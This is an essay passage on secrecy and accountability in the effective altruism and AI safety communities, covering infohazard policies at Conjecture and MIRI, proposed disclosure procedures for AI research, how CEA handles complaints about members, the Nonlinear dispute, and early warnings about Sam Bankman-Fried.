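Voting can also suppress a disclosure that ought to happen. Suppose ten employees know their company has hidden a failed safety test. They like their colleagues and fear for their jobs, so each has only a 40% chance of favouring publication. If each acts alone, somebody will almost certainly publish. If at least six of the ten must agree, the chance of publication drops to about 17%.

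Bostrom and colleagues discuss a real example, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. They suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the leak. They also concede that universal conformity might not have improved history, since unpopular individuals often brought about what people now consider progress.

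The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that concession much further. Its author argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and conformity already hold people back, and that anyone who wants information withheld should point to a specific harm. A commenter adds that the unilateralist's curse model assumes everyone is acting for the common good, but many officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

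The most useful test for an AI safety group is whether the people deciding to keep information secret would gain or lose from its disclosure. If disclosure would hurt them, their belief that the information should stay secret is weak evidence, and someone with nothing to lose from disclosure should decide instead. Researchers with an impressive result would usually gain from publishing it, so their reluctance to publish deserves much more weight.

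### Conjecture's rules

The AI safety company Conjecture has published its full *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks). Examples include code that trains neural networks faster and the news that Conjecture is interested in a technique someone else has already published, since this could draw attention to the technique. The policy explicitly excludes information that would merely damage the company's reputation.

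The policy has three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | All project members and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | All project members agree, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and Conjecture assumes it can never take the information back |

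When a project starts, its leader and an "infohazard coordinator" choose its secrecy level. Anyone can ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Work that could conceivably make AI more capable starts out secret. Moving an existing project from public or private to secret is harder, because whoever proposes the change has to convince the coordinator, and sudden secrecy may attract attention.

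Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. A member who wants to bring someone into a secret project first asks the project leader, then tells everyone on the list so they can object. The coordinator settles any disagreement. He can also veto a newcomer the whole team wants, but is supposed to do so only if he knows something about that person that the team doesn't.

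Employees may say that they are working on something secret, but nothing more. If somebody asks directly, they should admit that a policy prevents them from answering. The advice attached to the policy is less candid, and recommends that they usually avoid implying that there is anything hazardous to hide. An employee questioned by a stranger at a conference might not know which instruction to follow.

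Conjecture has its staff sign nondisclosure agreements and immediately dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders. It is lenient about mistakes and wants people to report them quickly. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who shares the secret can see how he made the decision.

The coordinator is Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive. If Leahy is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession judges him, and Conjecture may bring in outside reviewers. It was considering four well-known alignment researchers as trusted outsiders, but none had yet confirmed. Another version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), puts the chief science officer next in line and names no outsiders. Under either version, whoever judges the chief executive is likely to work for him. Conjecture could fix this by appointing an outside judge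 in advance.

In the comments on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, a reader from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, objected to needing everyone's consent and warned that waiting for outside reviewers could turn days into months. To keep researchers from putting off asking for help, the commenter suggested that reviewers agree in advance to answer within a month, and that the coordinator reply within two days when a team wants to add a collaborator. The commenter also suggested that at least two people should know every secret, because if only the chief executive does, he has nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with.

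Another reader noticed that the more people know a secret, the harder it is to share it with the rest of the company. Bostrom and colleagues also describe this problem, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most pessimistic person decides because anyone can block an action. If each member of a five-person project has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to release something safe, they will block 23% of safe releases. Fifteen members will block 54%. Strict rules make sense for very dangerous information, but here the strictness depends partly on team size, which has little to do with the danger.

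### Can thirty people keep a secret?

Conjecture justifies its short access lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. That falls to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance. The 95% case uses the same calculation as the example of the 30 researchers with a dangerous pathogen, where the chance that at least one would publish was 79%.

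The calculation assumes that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's, which is unlikely in a small company. Conjecture says that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak, and a whole office can be under stress at once. Suppose that in four years out of five morale is good and each person has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, while in the fifth year morale collapses and that chance falls to 79%. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 keep quiet in a given year is now about 59%, because the leaks are concentrated in the bad years.

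So the published figures probably exaggerate the risk for any given average level of discretion. Short lists still help, though. Cutting the list from 30 people to five raises the chance of keeping the secret from 21% to 77% if people leak independently, and from 59% to 82% in the example with good and bad years. In that example, avoiding a collapse in morale also helps, but less than shortening the list. With 30 people and no bad years, the chance is 74%.

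Secrecy can damage morale. Many of Conjecture's employees were young immigrants who socialized mostly with colleagues, and much of that time was spent talking about work. The company considered giving everyone at least one project they could discuss, and adding a trusted person to secret teams for emotional support, but it promised neither. In the same document, it says it should by default avoid employing people who struggle to keep secrets, which could discourage someone from admitting that they are struggling.

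Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules. It later said many had expressed support but none had publicly committed.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had gone further four years earlier. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* quotes the central rule that most results would stay inside MIRI "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually because releasing them would have a specific safety benefit. MIRI feared that open publication could help others build an uncontrolled superintelligence.

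Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed. But the failure gave outsiders little data, because they hadn't seen enough of the research to tell whether the ideas were bad or whether more criticism might have improved them.

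A former MIRI researcher said that staff were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. The researcher thought this rule protected almost nothing, since a rival can't work out an AI technique from knowing who has a secret. Letting people say that they had a secret project without describing it would have been enough, and Conjecture later adopted that rule. The researcher suspected that the real purpose was to control people by isolating them, but offered no direct evidence of this.

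Others defended MIRI by comparing it with military and intelligence work, where people routinely can't discuss projects with colleagues or even admit that some exist. One suggested that many researchers preferred to say nothing because that was simpler than remembering what they were allowed to say. The former researcher answered that the rule had been compulsory. A defender of the policy described a much gentler one, under which work could be made public without any bureaucracy if everyone on the project thought it obviously should be. On this view, the policy existed so that nobody felt pressed to decide about publication too early.

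The military comparison shows that strict secrecy between colleagues can work and needn't be sinister. But people with security clearances have detailed written rules and someone to consult when in doubt, and most have friends unconnected to their work. At MIRI, colleagues were often also friends, and a ban on asking about work removed a normal way of finding out whether an idea was any good. The former researcher is still right that a rule that conceals almost nothing useful doesn't justify cutting colleagues off from one another. The secrecy between research groups at Leverage Research, another organisation close to the rationalist community, raises similar concerns.

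MIRI has since changed direction. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and would now prioritise public communication and policy, hoping for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. Later that year, a member of its communications team told the EA Forum user Roko that MIRI was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had set up a team to study the technical side of governance. An organisation trying to convince the public has far less reason to keep its work private.

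### Roko's basilisk

The best-known attempt to suppress an idea in these communities failed. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to create it, because the threat would give people a reason to help now. By this reasoning, only people who had heard the argument would be in danger, so reading it might be harmful. Some readers found this distressing.

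Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, angrily rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for about five years. He later explained that he hadn't thought the argument was correct and was shocked that somebody who believed they had found a dangerous idea would publish it. But the deletion convinced many outsiders that LessWrong took the threat seriously. The idea became known as "Roko's basilisk", and articles about it reached vastly more people than the original post would have. The ban also stopped members from explaining on LessWrong why the argument fails, so frightened readers couldn't find a rebuttal there.

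A year after the deletion, Bostrom wrote that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because people infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's dull memoir, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Famous failures are a biased sample, because nobody hears about the posts that moderators quietly removed with their authors' consent. The basilisk case is therefore better evidence about how to remove a post than about whether to remove it. A moderator can write to the author privately, hide the post without a public rebuke, and say in general terms what kind of harm is at issue. Members should remain free to discuss whether the removal was right. If the harm comes from people believing a bad argument, a clear refutation will usually protect them better than silence.

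### Rules that nobody can explain

In EA's biosecurity work, which aims to prevent catastrophic pandemics, the secret information can be far more dangerous than Roko's argument. A detailed account of how to cause a pandemic could help someone do it. Even experienced specialists disagree about how much is safe to say, and newcomers can't safely learn the way people usually do, by trying things and being corrected. A junior researcher has to reveal an idea to ask whether it is too dangerous to discuss, and a senior colleague who explains exactly why it is dangerous adds to the risk. The junior researcher also can't work out a rule by watching senior colleagues who would give different answers.

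Newcomers are safest saying nothing unusual. In 2023 one researcher complained that they kept returning to a few approved ideas, mainly protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, although other defences were promising. Newcomers could in principle learn the reasoning in private conversations, but much of the field depended on one funder, now called Coefficient Giving, whose staff were especially cautious and had little time.

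Outsiders have even less information. For example, a campaigner might want governments to stockpile high-quality powered respirators for 1% of the world's population. At $500 each, 80 million respirators would cost $40 billion, and they would last only about five years. An official deciding whether that is worthwhile needs to know which pandemics the campaigner has in mind and why ordinary masks wouldn't be enough, but the campaigner may feel unable to say. One professor who was broadly sympathetic to EA couldn't see how its biosecurity specialists hoped to solve a problem they couldn't discuss.

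People in the field have suggested a written manual, a trusted person whom beginners can message with questions, and a private forum with vetted members. The manual would be the most useful of these, provided it contained worked examples. The examples could be old controversies whose details are already widely known, or invented cases. For each one, two or three specialists would explain what they would publish and where they disagree. Beginners would then learn that specialists differ, instead of mistaking one cautious person's habits for the rule.

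AI safety organisations often keep quiet for reasons unrelated to dangerous information. A grantmaker in the field acknowledged that silence also came from lack of time, worries about public relations and relationships with prospective donors. Organisations should state these ordinary reasons openly, because citing infohazards instead makes real infohazards harder to recognise.

### Making secrecy accountable

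In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a procedure for deciding such cases openly. He starts from the example of drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. AI safety researchers could likewise publish much of the evidence for a claim without publishing the dangerous part. His code has a "disclosure ladder" with four levels.

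| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, test methods and overall results |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks, and with a recorded reason |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material goes to vetted outsiders who try to reproduce or break the result |
| L3: delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, and the material itself once the risk falls or defences exist |

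Under Navaie's code, researchers who want to withhold something must convince a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert. The committee must write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level it has chosen, and when it will reconsider. Leaving out any of these is a reason to refuse the request.

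The committee then publishes a short log entry recording what kind of material it has withheld, at which level and until when, and the members sign it by name. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to reconsider on time. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must have taken no part in the original decision.

This is much better than leaving the decision to a single company's coordinator, but it has weak points. The lead researcher helps to judge their own request. A company may also replace the outside expert with its own safety team when the relevant knowledge is proprietary, although it still needs a named outside reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. The log could also create an attention hazard. Navaie thinks that publishing a restriction's existence and a basic reason for it doesn't defeat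 its purpose, but Conjecture treats even its interest in a known technique as dangerous. A vague entry such as "training method, withheld until June" would usually be safe. Where it isn't, the committee could lodge the entry with an outside body instead of publishing it.

Suppose a company says it has a secret method for stopping its models from helping to make biological weapons. Before any testing, it could publish a hash of the relevant files, a short string of characters calculated from their contents. Any later change to the files would change the hash, so everyone could check that the company is still talking about the same method. The company would then give vetted outsiders controlled access and let them try to get round the method. The outsiders would publish the kinds of attack they tried, the constraints they worked under, their criteria for success and their findings, but leave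 out details that would help an attacker.

Navaie adds that funders and publishers should choose some claims for independent testing by lottery, so that a company can't offer only its best results. Companies should also disclose any access their own researchers had that outsiders would lack. The company must not be able to stop the testers from publishing an unfavourable verdict, and this condition matters more than any of the technical devices.

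The code is still a proposal. Navaie tried its scoring system on eight published papers, mainly to see whether people could apply it consistently. No organisation has yet tested whether following the code improves research or reduces leaks.

These checks matter when a group wants other people to rely on its secret. A group that wants donors to fund secret research, or a government to accept that a model is safe, should accept the drawbacks of letting somebody check its claims. Outsiders have little to verify if, for example, Conjecture finds a faster way of training networks and never uses it.

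### What AI companies disclose

AI companies have been publishing less for years, partly for safety and partly for commercial advantage. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. Readers could not tell how much each reason had contributed.

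California now requires something like Navaie's log from the largest developers. Under a law in force since January 2026, they must publish their safety frameworks. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or the public, but they must describe the kind of material they redacted, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. The law also lets them confidentially send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

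*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that risk-modelling specialists at a workshop favoured a similar division. They wanted to share general findings widely and reserve detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Some thought an outline of how a risk model works would often be more useful than its exact figures, and less sensitive. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose problems, since companies that expect a lawsuit have good reason to keep quiet.

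Companies also have a competitive reason to keep quiet about a danger. When a company warns that its newest model can do something dangerous, it reveals its progress to competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses a mathematical model in which a rival sees the warning and decides whether to bring forward its next investment. If the evidence of danger is also a strong enough sign of competitive progress, some warnings make the rival speed up. The most advanced companies lose most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying companies to report produces more warnings, but also makes each one more likely to set off a race.

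In Ding's model, a confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce that effect. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how often real companies behave this way. A confidential channel also excludes independent critics who might notice that a warning is exaggerated or that the company's proposed defence won't work. A regulator that receives such warnings could publish their number and the kinds of danger they describe, and give a few independent researchers access to the details.

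## Handling complaints about members

Keeping complaints secret protects people who report misconduct. Someone who says that a well-connected member harassed them may lose friends, housing and work if that member finds out. But the member can't answer a charge that nobody will describe, so whoever decides the case hears only one side.

CEA's Community Health team has described in unusual detail how it handles complaints about members. Wise's 2022 account is still the most complete, though the team has since changed some of its practices.

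### From report to restriction

People usually make a complaint through an online form, which they can fill in anonymously. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Contact our team* page, the team wants to hear about even minor concerns, because several small reports about one person can reveal a pattern. Anonymous reporters should leave a throwaway email address, since the team may be unable to act if it can't ask them questions.

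The team then asks how much confidentiality the reporter wants. Under the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024), a reporter can ask the caseworker not to tell even teammates, or to keep the report from the accused. The reporter can also allow the team to give the accused a summary of the type of concern, or ask it to do nothing unless somebody else complains. The team may ask the reporter to reconsider, but it generally accepts a refusal.

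There are exceptions. If someone is in serious danger, the team may warn them or the authorities, which it did once between 2015 and 2024. It may also have to tell the lawyers at Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that hosted CEA when the policy took effect, about possible crimes or misconduct by the charity's own people. Someone making a report can ask an assistant whether a person works for the charity, and the assistant doesn't pass the name to caseworkers. The policy suggests including a few other names to disguise the one that matters.

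If the reporter agrees, a caseworker outlines the complaint to the accused and asks for their side. Wise found that the reporter and the accused typically agreed on the basic facts but often disagreed about what the facts meant. Some cases ended with apologies, and in others she was never sure what had happened.

The team can talk to the accused, bar them from CEA's programmes, or refer the reporter to a local organiser, an employer, a lawyer or the police. In a fictionalised example on CEA's site, a group organiser passes on several reports of misconduct by a member called "Frank". CEA stops admitting Frank to its programmes "for a time" and advises the organiser on setting limits in the group.

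It is less clear who else hears about a complaint. An apparently older version of the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists informing other EA groups and organisations among the team's usual responses. The current version omits this from its examples, but the team may still do it.

People considering a complaint also worry about what funders will hear. In a 2021 email, Wise said that funders sometimes asked for her impressions of applicants, and that it was hard to keep what people told her separate from what funders heard. A community member objected that nobody can safely report a conflict to someone who also evaluates them, because conflicts make almost everyone involved look bad. Wise replied that she wasn't sure she had ever given funders an impression of someone based on what that person had told her.

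Under the current rules, if someone privately tells the team something unflattering about themselves and the team has no other source for it, the team won't use it against them by default. This is an improvement, but it doesn't protect people who report someone if that person also accuses them. The team has declined to promise never to act against people who come to it. In many disputes each side has complaints about the other, and such a promise would favour whoever complained first.

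### A year of cases

Wise's account ends with anonymised summaries of the interpersonal cases her team handled over about a year, roughly 2021. She gives the total as 19, but the list has 20 entries. Three cases led to exclusion, 13 to a conversation, advice or passing on information, and four to no action.

Two of the three exclusions were from CEA events. One of those two people had reportedly put another member in physical danger on purpose and sent them threatening messages, and written correspondence appeared to confirm this. In the third case, someone with many past accusations against them posted in an EA Facebook group offering to host travellers. The moderators, including Wise, deleted the post and later removed the person from the group.

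The middle group ranges from trivial problems to very serious ones. One person wanted to avoid someone else at a virtual conference. Another reported that a community member had sexually assaulted them years earlier. The two were already in a restorative justice programme, and the victim didn't want the other person removed or publicly identified. Wise met the person who had committed the assault and told them that if they violated anyone's boundaries again, she would warn others. Because the victim's wishes carry so much weight, a serious offence can have a mild outcome.

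Two of the four cases that ended in no action involved accusations of abuse. In the first, Wise spoke to both people and concluded that the accuser was, if anything, more in the wrong. In the second, she spoke to the accuser and someone else who knew the situation, and decided that the accused had made bad relationship choices but hadn't been abusive. In another case, a grantmaker had heard a vague report of misconduct, which turned out to be less serious when Wise traced it to its source. Further inquiry helped the accused in all three cases, so some of the people the team restricts without hearing their side would probably also have had a good answer.

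The list can't show how much misconduct there was. Twenty cases could come from a community with 25 incidents or one with 500, and a rise in reports could mean that behaviour has got worse or that more people trust the team. A former CEA employee wrote in 2026 that many women had told her about harassment they had never reported to CEA. The list also doesn't show whether people behaved better after Wise talked to them. CEA now says the cases come from a time when the team took on more minor issues, so they are a poor guide to what it would do today.

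### Barring "Steve"

Wise illustrates the hardest problem with "Steve", a composite of several real people. His former partner says he intimidated her during an argument. Someone from a place he used to live says he had a bad reputation in several EA groups there for being pushy, and one local person says he pressured them to let him stay in their home when they wanted him to leave. None of them wants Steve to know who they are. When he applies to EA Global, Wise tells him he can't come to CEA events because of multiple concerns. He asks what they are, and she says she can't tell him.

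She admits this would be unfair if the reports were wrong. Some universities let staff break confidentiality for the good of the community, but she refuses to. Breaking it might solve one case, but that reporter and the people they talked to would be less willing to come forward again. "I never want someone to regret talking to me about a problem," she writes. The argument is strongest in a small community, where the accused may be friends with the reporter's landlord or sit on a panel that decides their next grant.

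A commenter replied that courts developed due process for good reasons, and that any community which punishes people on secret evidence will eventually repeat the injustices that due process was created to prevent. Wise herself says that hearing from the accused sometimes greatly changes her understanding. Two friends could also abuse the system by each making a confidential report about a rival, who would never have a chance to point out that they were friends. Even if the process is honest, Steve can't tell whether CEA barred him for his conduct or for something he wrote about CEA.

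The number of complaints can also be misleading. Suppose one member in 50 behaves harmfully, and that in any year 30% of harmful members and 1% of harmless ones attract a complaint. Someone with one complaint then has a 38% chance of being harmful. A second, independent complaint raises that to 95%, but if the second person is only repeating what they heard from the first, it stays at 38%. Steve's bad reputation in several groups could come from several incidents or from one story that spread. A caseworker can investigate this without alerting him by asking each person what they saw themselves and who told them the rest.

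The team can also tell Steve part of what was reported. Its current policy lets reporters agree to let the team share a summary of the type of concern. Wise could write that people in more than one place say he ignored requests to stop or to leave, and that CEA will keep him out of its events for a year and then review the case. Mentioning the dispute over the house would identify the host, but the general description probably wouldn't. Steve could then give his side, or at least know which behaviour to change. If even that description would identify a reporter, the caseworker could ask whether the reporter would allow it to be shared after a few months, or if somebody else complains.

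A time limit reduces the harm of a mistake and forces somebody to reconsider. When it runs out, someone who had no part in the original decision should review the case, since a dangerous person doesn't become safe just because a year has passed. One caseworker can also remove the names from a file and let another decide on the response. The team says it has done this in some cases, and the EA Forum's moderators do it in many of theirs. This works less well when the accused is famous enough to recognise from the description.

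The more a restriction would harm the accused, the more they should be told. CEA can reasonably refuse someone a conference place for a year on credible confidential evidence. But AI safety has so few funders and employers that a private warning to one of them can end a career, so the accused should have a chance to respond first, except in an emergency. Wise prefers to keep restrictions private because that does less damage if the concerns are false, but people can't correct a warning they never learn about.

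### The Nonlinear dispute

An accuser who doesn't trust a private process can go public. This has sometimes worked, as when rationalist groups excluded Brent Dill in 2018 after former partners publicly accused him of abuse. The dispute over Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects, was much harder to settle.

In September 2023 Ben Pace of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, published a long post about Nonlinear. He based it mainly on the accounts of two people he called Alice and Chloe, who had lived, worked and travelled with Nonlinear's founders. They alleged that the founders paid them little, left them isolated and financially dependent, and discouraged them from criticising the organisation. Nonlinear disputed this description. Pace told readers that he had searched for negative information and hadn't tried to give a balanced account.

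Two of Pace's decisions drew particular criticism. He paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each, which he disclosed in the post, and he refused to delay publication. He went through the allegations with Nonlinear's founders shortly before publishing, and they asked for a week to gather evidence against the allegations. One founder, Emerson Spartz, threatened to sue for libel if Pace didn't wait, but Pace published anyway. His defenders argued that the sources feared retaliation and that a delay would have given Nonlinear time to pressure them.

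Nonlinear replied in December with a detailed rebuttal and more than 100 pages of supporting material. Alice had said that when she was ill with COVID abroad, she couldn't get the vegan food she needed and barely ate for two days. Nonlinear published messages that it said showed people offering and fetching her vegan food. On pay, both sides agreed that Chloe received $1,000 a month while Nonlinear covered her living and travel costs. Nonlinear valued the package at around $70,000 a year, but critics answered that staff can't save the value of a plane ticket their employer chose or spend it on something else.

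The rebuttal persuaded many readers that Pace had published some false or misleading claims. Others thought it did not answer the most important complaint, that people so dependent on their employers for housing, travel and company were poorly placed to object to anything. Nonlinear also attacked the honesty of Alice and Chloe and published unflattering claims about them. The founders considered this a necessary defence, while critics saw it as the retaliation the sources had feared. No court or independent investigator has settled whose account is right.

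Unlike Steve, Nonlinear's founders knew the accusations and could answer them. But their full answer came three months later, when many readers had made up their minds and the rest faced hundreds of pages of competing evidence. A public accusation also stays online under the organisation's name, whereas a private ban from CEA events can end quietly. Alice and Chloe had less protection than Steve's accusers, since pseudonyms hide little from people who know who worked where.

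Pace should have given Nonlinear the week it asked for. He had been investigating for months, so another week would have made little difference, and he could have protected his sources by fixing a publication date that no threat would change. His payments to sources are easier to defend, since people can lose work and friends by speaking out, and he disclosed the payments. But paying people only if they help with a damaging story gives future sources a reason to exaggerate. A separate fund could cover witnesses' costs on both sides, whatever an investigation finds.

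An independent investigator could have examined both sides' messages before anyone published a verdict. That would have required Nonlinear to cooperate and both sides to accept the investigator. When an organisation refuses, or when people are in danger now, a public warning may be the only way to reach those at risk.

### When the accused is a friend and a board member

A February 2023 TIME article led to the best-documented change in how CEA handles complaints. It reported women's allegations of sexual harassment and abuse in EA, and several people interviewed described the movement as "cult-like". Wise acknowledged to the magazine that there had been reports of harassment, but questioned whether the movement was responsible. She said that sexual misconduct happens throughout society and that some of the accused had done little more than attend an event years earlier.

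One of the accused was an influential figure in EA. A woman told the magazine that he had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she was surprised to find that she was expected to stay in his home, and that he made an explicit sexual remark to her there. Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues identified him in *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation* as Owen Cotton-Barratt, a fellow member of the board of Effective Ventures UK. He resigned from the board. His account differed from the article's in scope and emphasis, but he said he had made significant mistakes in this case and regretted his behaviour in others.

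The woman had told Wise about it in 2021, several years after it happened. Wise disclosed her own friendship with Cotton-Barratt, but they went ahead because neither could think of a better option. Wise spoke to him and some of his colleagues. He apologised, and the woman said she felt relieved, so the case would have looked like a success in a table of outcomes.

Wise then learned of other questionable interactions, some from Cotton-Barratt himself, but she didn't take the pattern seriously enough. A few months before the article, he told her he had made another woman uncomfortable, and she didn't contact that woman. She told her manager only part of the story. She also didn't think through his seat on the board of the charity that employed her. In the comments on the statement by Zabel and colleagues, a reader asked whether anyone would have investigated him without the article. Wise hoped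 she would eventually have told the board, but conceded that "it's possible I wouldn't have recognized this." She apologised publicly.

The Effective Ventures boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate. In *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*, published in January 2024, the boards concluded that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, in some cases after Wise had told him this was inappropriate. They also found that he had kept trying to contact at least one person who had asked him to stop. Cotton-Barratt said the last finding confused him, but he accepted the overall picture as broadly accurate and apologised. The boards banned him from the charity's activities for two years from his resignation and required him to complete training on sexual misconduct.

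They found no clear evidence that friendship had unduly biased Wise. But the team had no formal way to hand a case to someone else because of a friendship, no clear rule about when to tell the board, and few checks on her decisions. Her colleagues, apart from her manager, knew nothing about the concerns until the article appeared. The boards decided against disciplining anyone and ordered the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to involve others.

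Hiring a law firm didn't remove the conflict between confidentiality and the right of reply. The boards let only their own members and lawyers see the full report, to protect witnesses. Cotton-Barratt saw a draft of the public summary but couldn't respond to the report itself. He did know the main accusations and, unlike Steve, could publish his own account next to the findings.

The team had begun changing its practices before the boards reported. More than one person now sees most cases, especially those involving powerful people, and the team set out to build a system that flags separate complaints about the same person. Caseworkers contact possible witnesses more readily and leave cases involving their friends to others. In one difficult case, two caseworkers wrote down their questions and proposals separately before comparing them, which is a good habit because the second person can't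 simply agree with the first.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) current rules treat close friends, housemates, past and present partners and personal funders as conflicts of interest. They also cover people with power over the team, including its managers, the leaders of Effective Ventures and major funders of its work. In those cases the team consults CEA's leadership or lawyers about alternatives, such as "the possibility of hiring an outside second opinion," but the rules don't require one. Complaints about the team go to Wise, who now manages it, or to her manager or CEA's chief executive, and the rules name nobody outside CEA. As with Conjecture's secrecy rules, it would be better to appoint the outsider before anyone needs one. Otherwise, leaders may help decide who investigates them or the donors they depend on.

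### A complaint inside CEA

These reforms applied to the Community Health team, which is separate from CEA's human resources (HR) department. In early 2026 a former member of CEA's events team published an account of how CEA had treated her as an employee. She wrote that in November 2024 a male colleague sent HR, the chief executive and others a document that described her rape, which had happened outside work, and speculated about her mental health. By her account, nobody who received it acted to protect her for about nine months, and she knew about it only because one recipient told her informally. She also wrote that the Community Health team tried to step in, but CEA told it to leave the matter to HR.

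She filed a formal complaint in August 2025, and she says outside lawyers concluded that the document was harassment. CEA ordered the two not to have contact but expected them to keep working in the same office and didn't bar him from the events she organised. She resigned and appealed to the board, whose investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

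Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive and one of the people who received the document, apologised publicly and accepted that CEA had made serious mistakes. He said that the colleague had sent the document to complain about someone's behaviour. Staff had focused on handling that complaint confidentially and failed to investigate what else the document contained. But a duty to protect someone who complains doesn't cover misconduct in the complaint. HR could have removed the material about her, stopped the document from spreading and told her about it, while still investigating the complaint.

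The colleague has left CEA. CEA has also hired an experienced HR manager and introduced a new policy on relations between staff. The former employee still doesn't know whether CEA changed course because of the second investigation or because she had told the board she would write about it. CEA paid her a settlement and agreed to leave out a confidentiality clause, so she could publish her account.

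## Checking leaders and funders

The former CEA employee could appeal to CEA's board, which oversees the chief executive. Many influential people in AI safety have nobody above them who would hear a complaint.

Screening rarely reaches leaders and funders, because most of it happens when someone joins. Students fill in a form to get a place at a conference, but a founder may have joined before the form existed or may have written it, and donors never apply because organisations apply to them. Sam Bankman-Fried, for example, was an undergraduate when he met William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, in 2013, and was on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's American arm by 2018.

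Dependence also affects how people judge the warnings they do hear. Suppose a donor offers a charity $20 million, and its trustees think there is a 10% chance that he is a fraud. If he is, the charity will have to repay the money and will lose another $30 million in legal costs and other donations. Accepting looks sensible to the trustees because the charity's expected gain is $15 million (90% of $20 million, minus 10% of $30 million). But suppose his association with the charity also makes him look honest, and customers entrust his company with an extra $500 million, all of which they will lose if he is a fraud. Their expected loss is $50 million. Even trustees who aren't greedy can overlook that loss, because they never meet the customers.

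### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been CEA's chief executive. They meant it to earn money for EA causes, and two EA donors provided its first capital. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) describes how the founders fell out, based on documents from the period and interviews with seven people.

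In April 2018 four Alameda executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned. They had prepared a document accusing him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of not telling investors about poor performance. He refused, so they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. One of those who left, Naia Bouscal, told TIME that Alameda had no clear record of its trades, didn't know how much money it had, and kept its own capital and its trading money in one pool.

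Around the same time, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Mac Aulay said Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had manoeuvred to own the whole company after promising otherwise, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

How the leaders viewed this is less clear. Some of TIME's sources said the leaders treated it as an ordinary start-up quarrel or one person's word against another's. In an email to other senior figures, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed their worries as "rumor". Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of disputes from her time at CEA. According to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022), CEA's trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action. Bankman-Fried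 left the board in 2019. CEA held an internal inquiry at some point that year, and a person contacted for it said that MacAskill conducted part of it, although he was Bankman-Fried's friend.

MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while a later investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. In 2024 interviews, MacAskill said he had known about the split at Alameda but had not suspected fraud.

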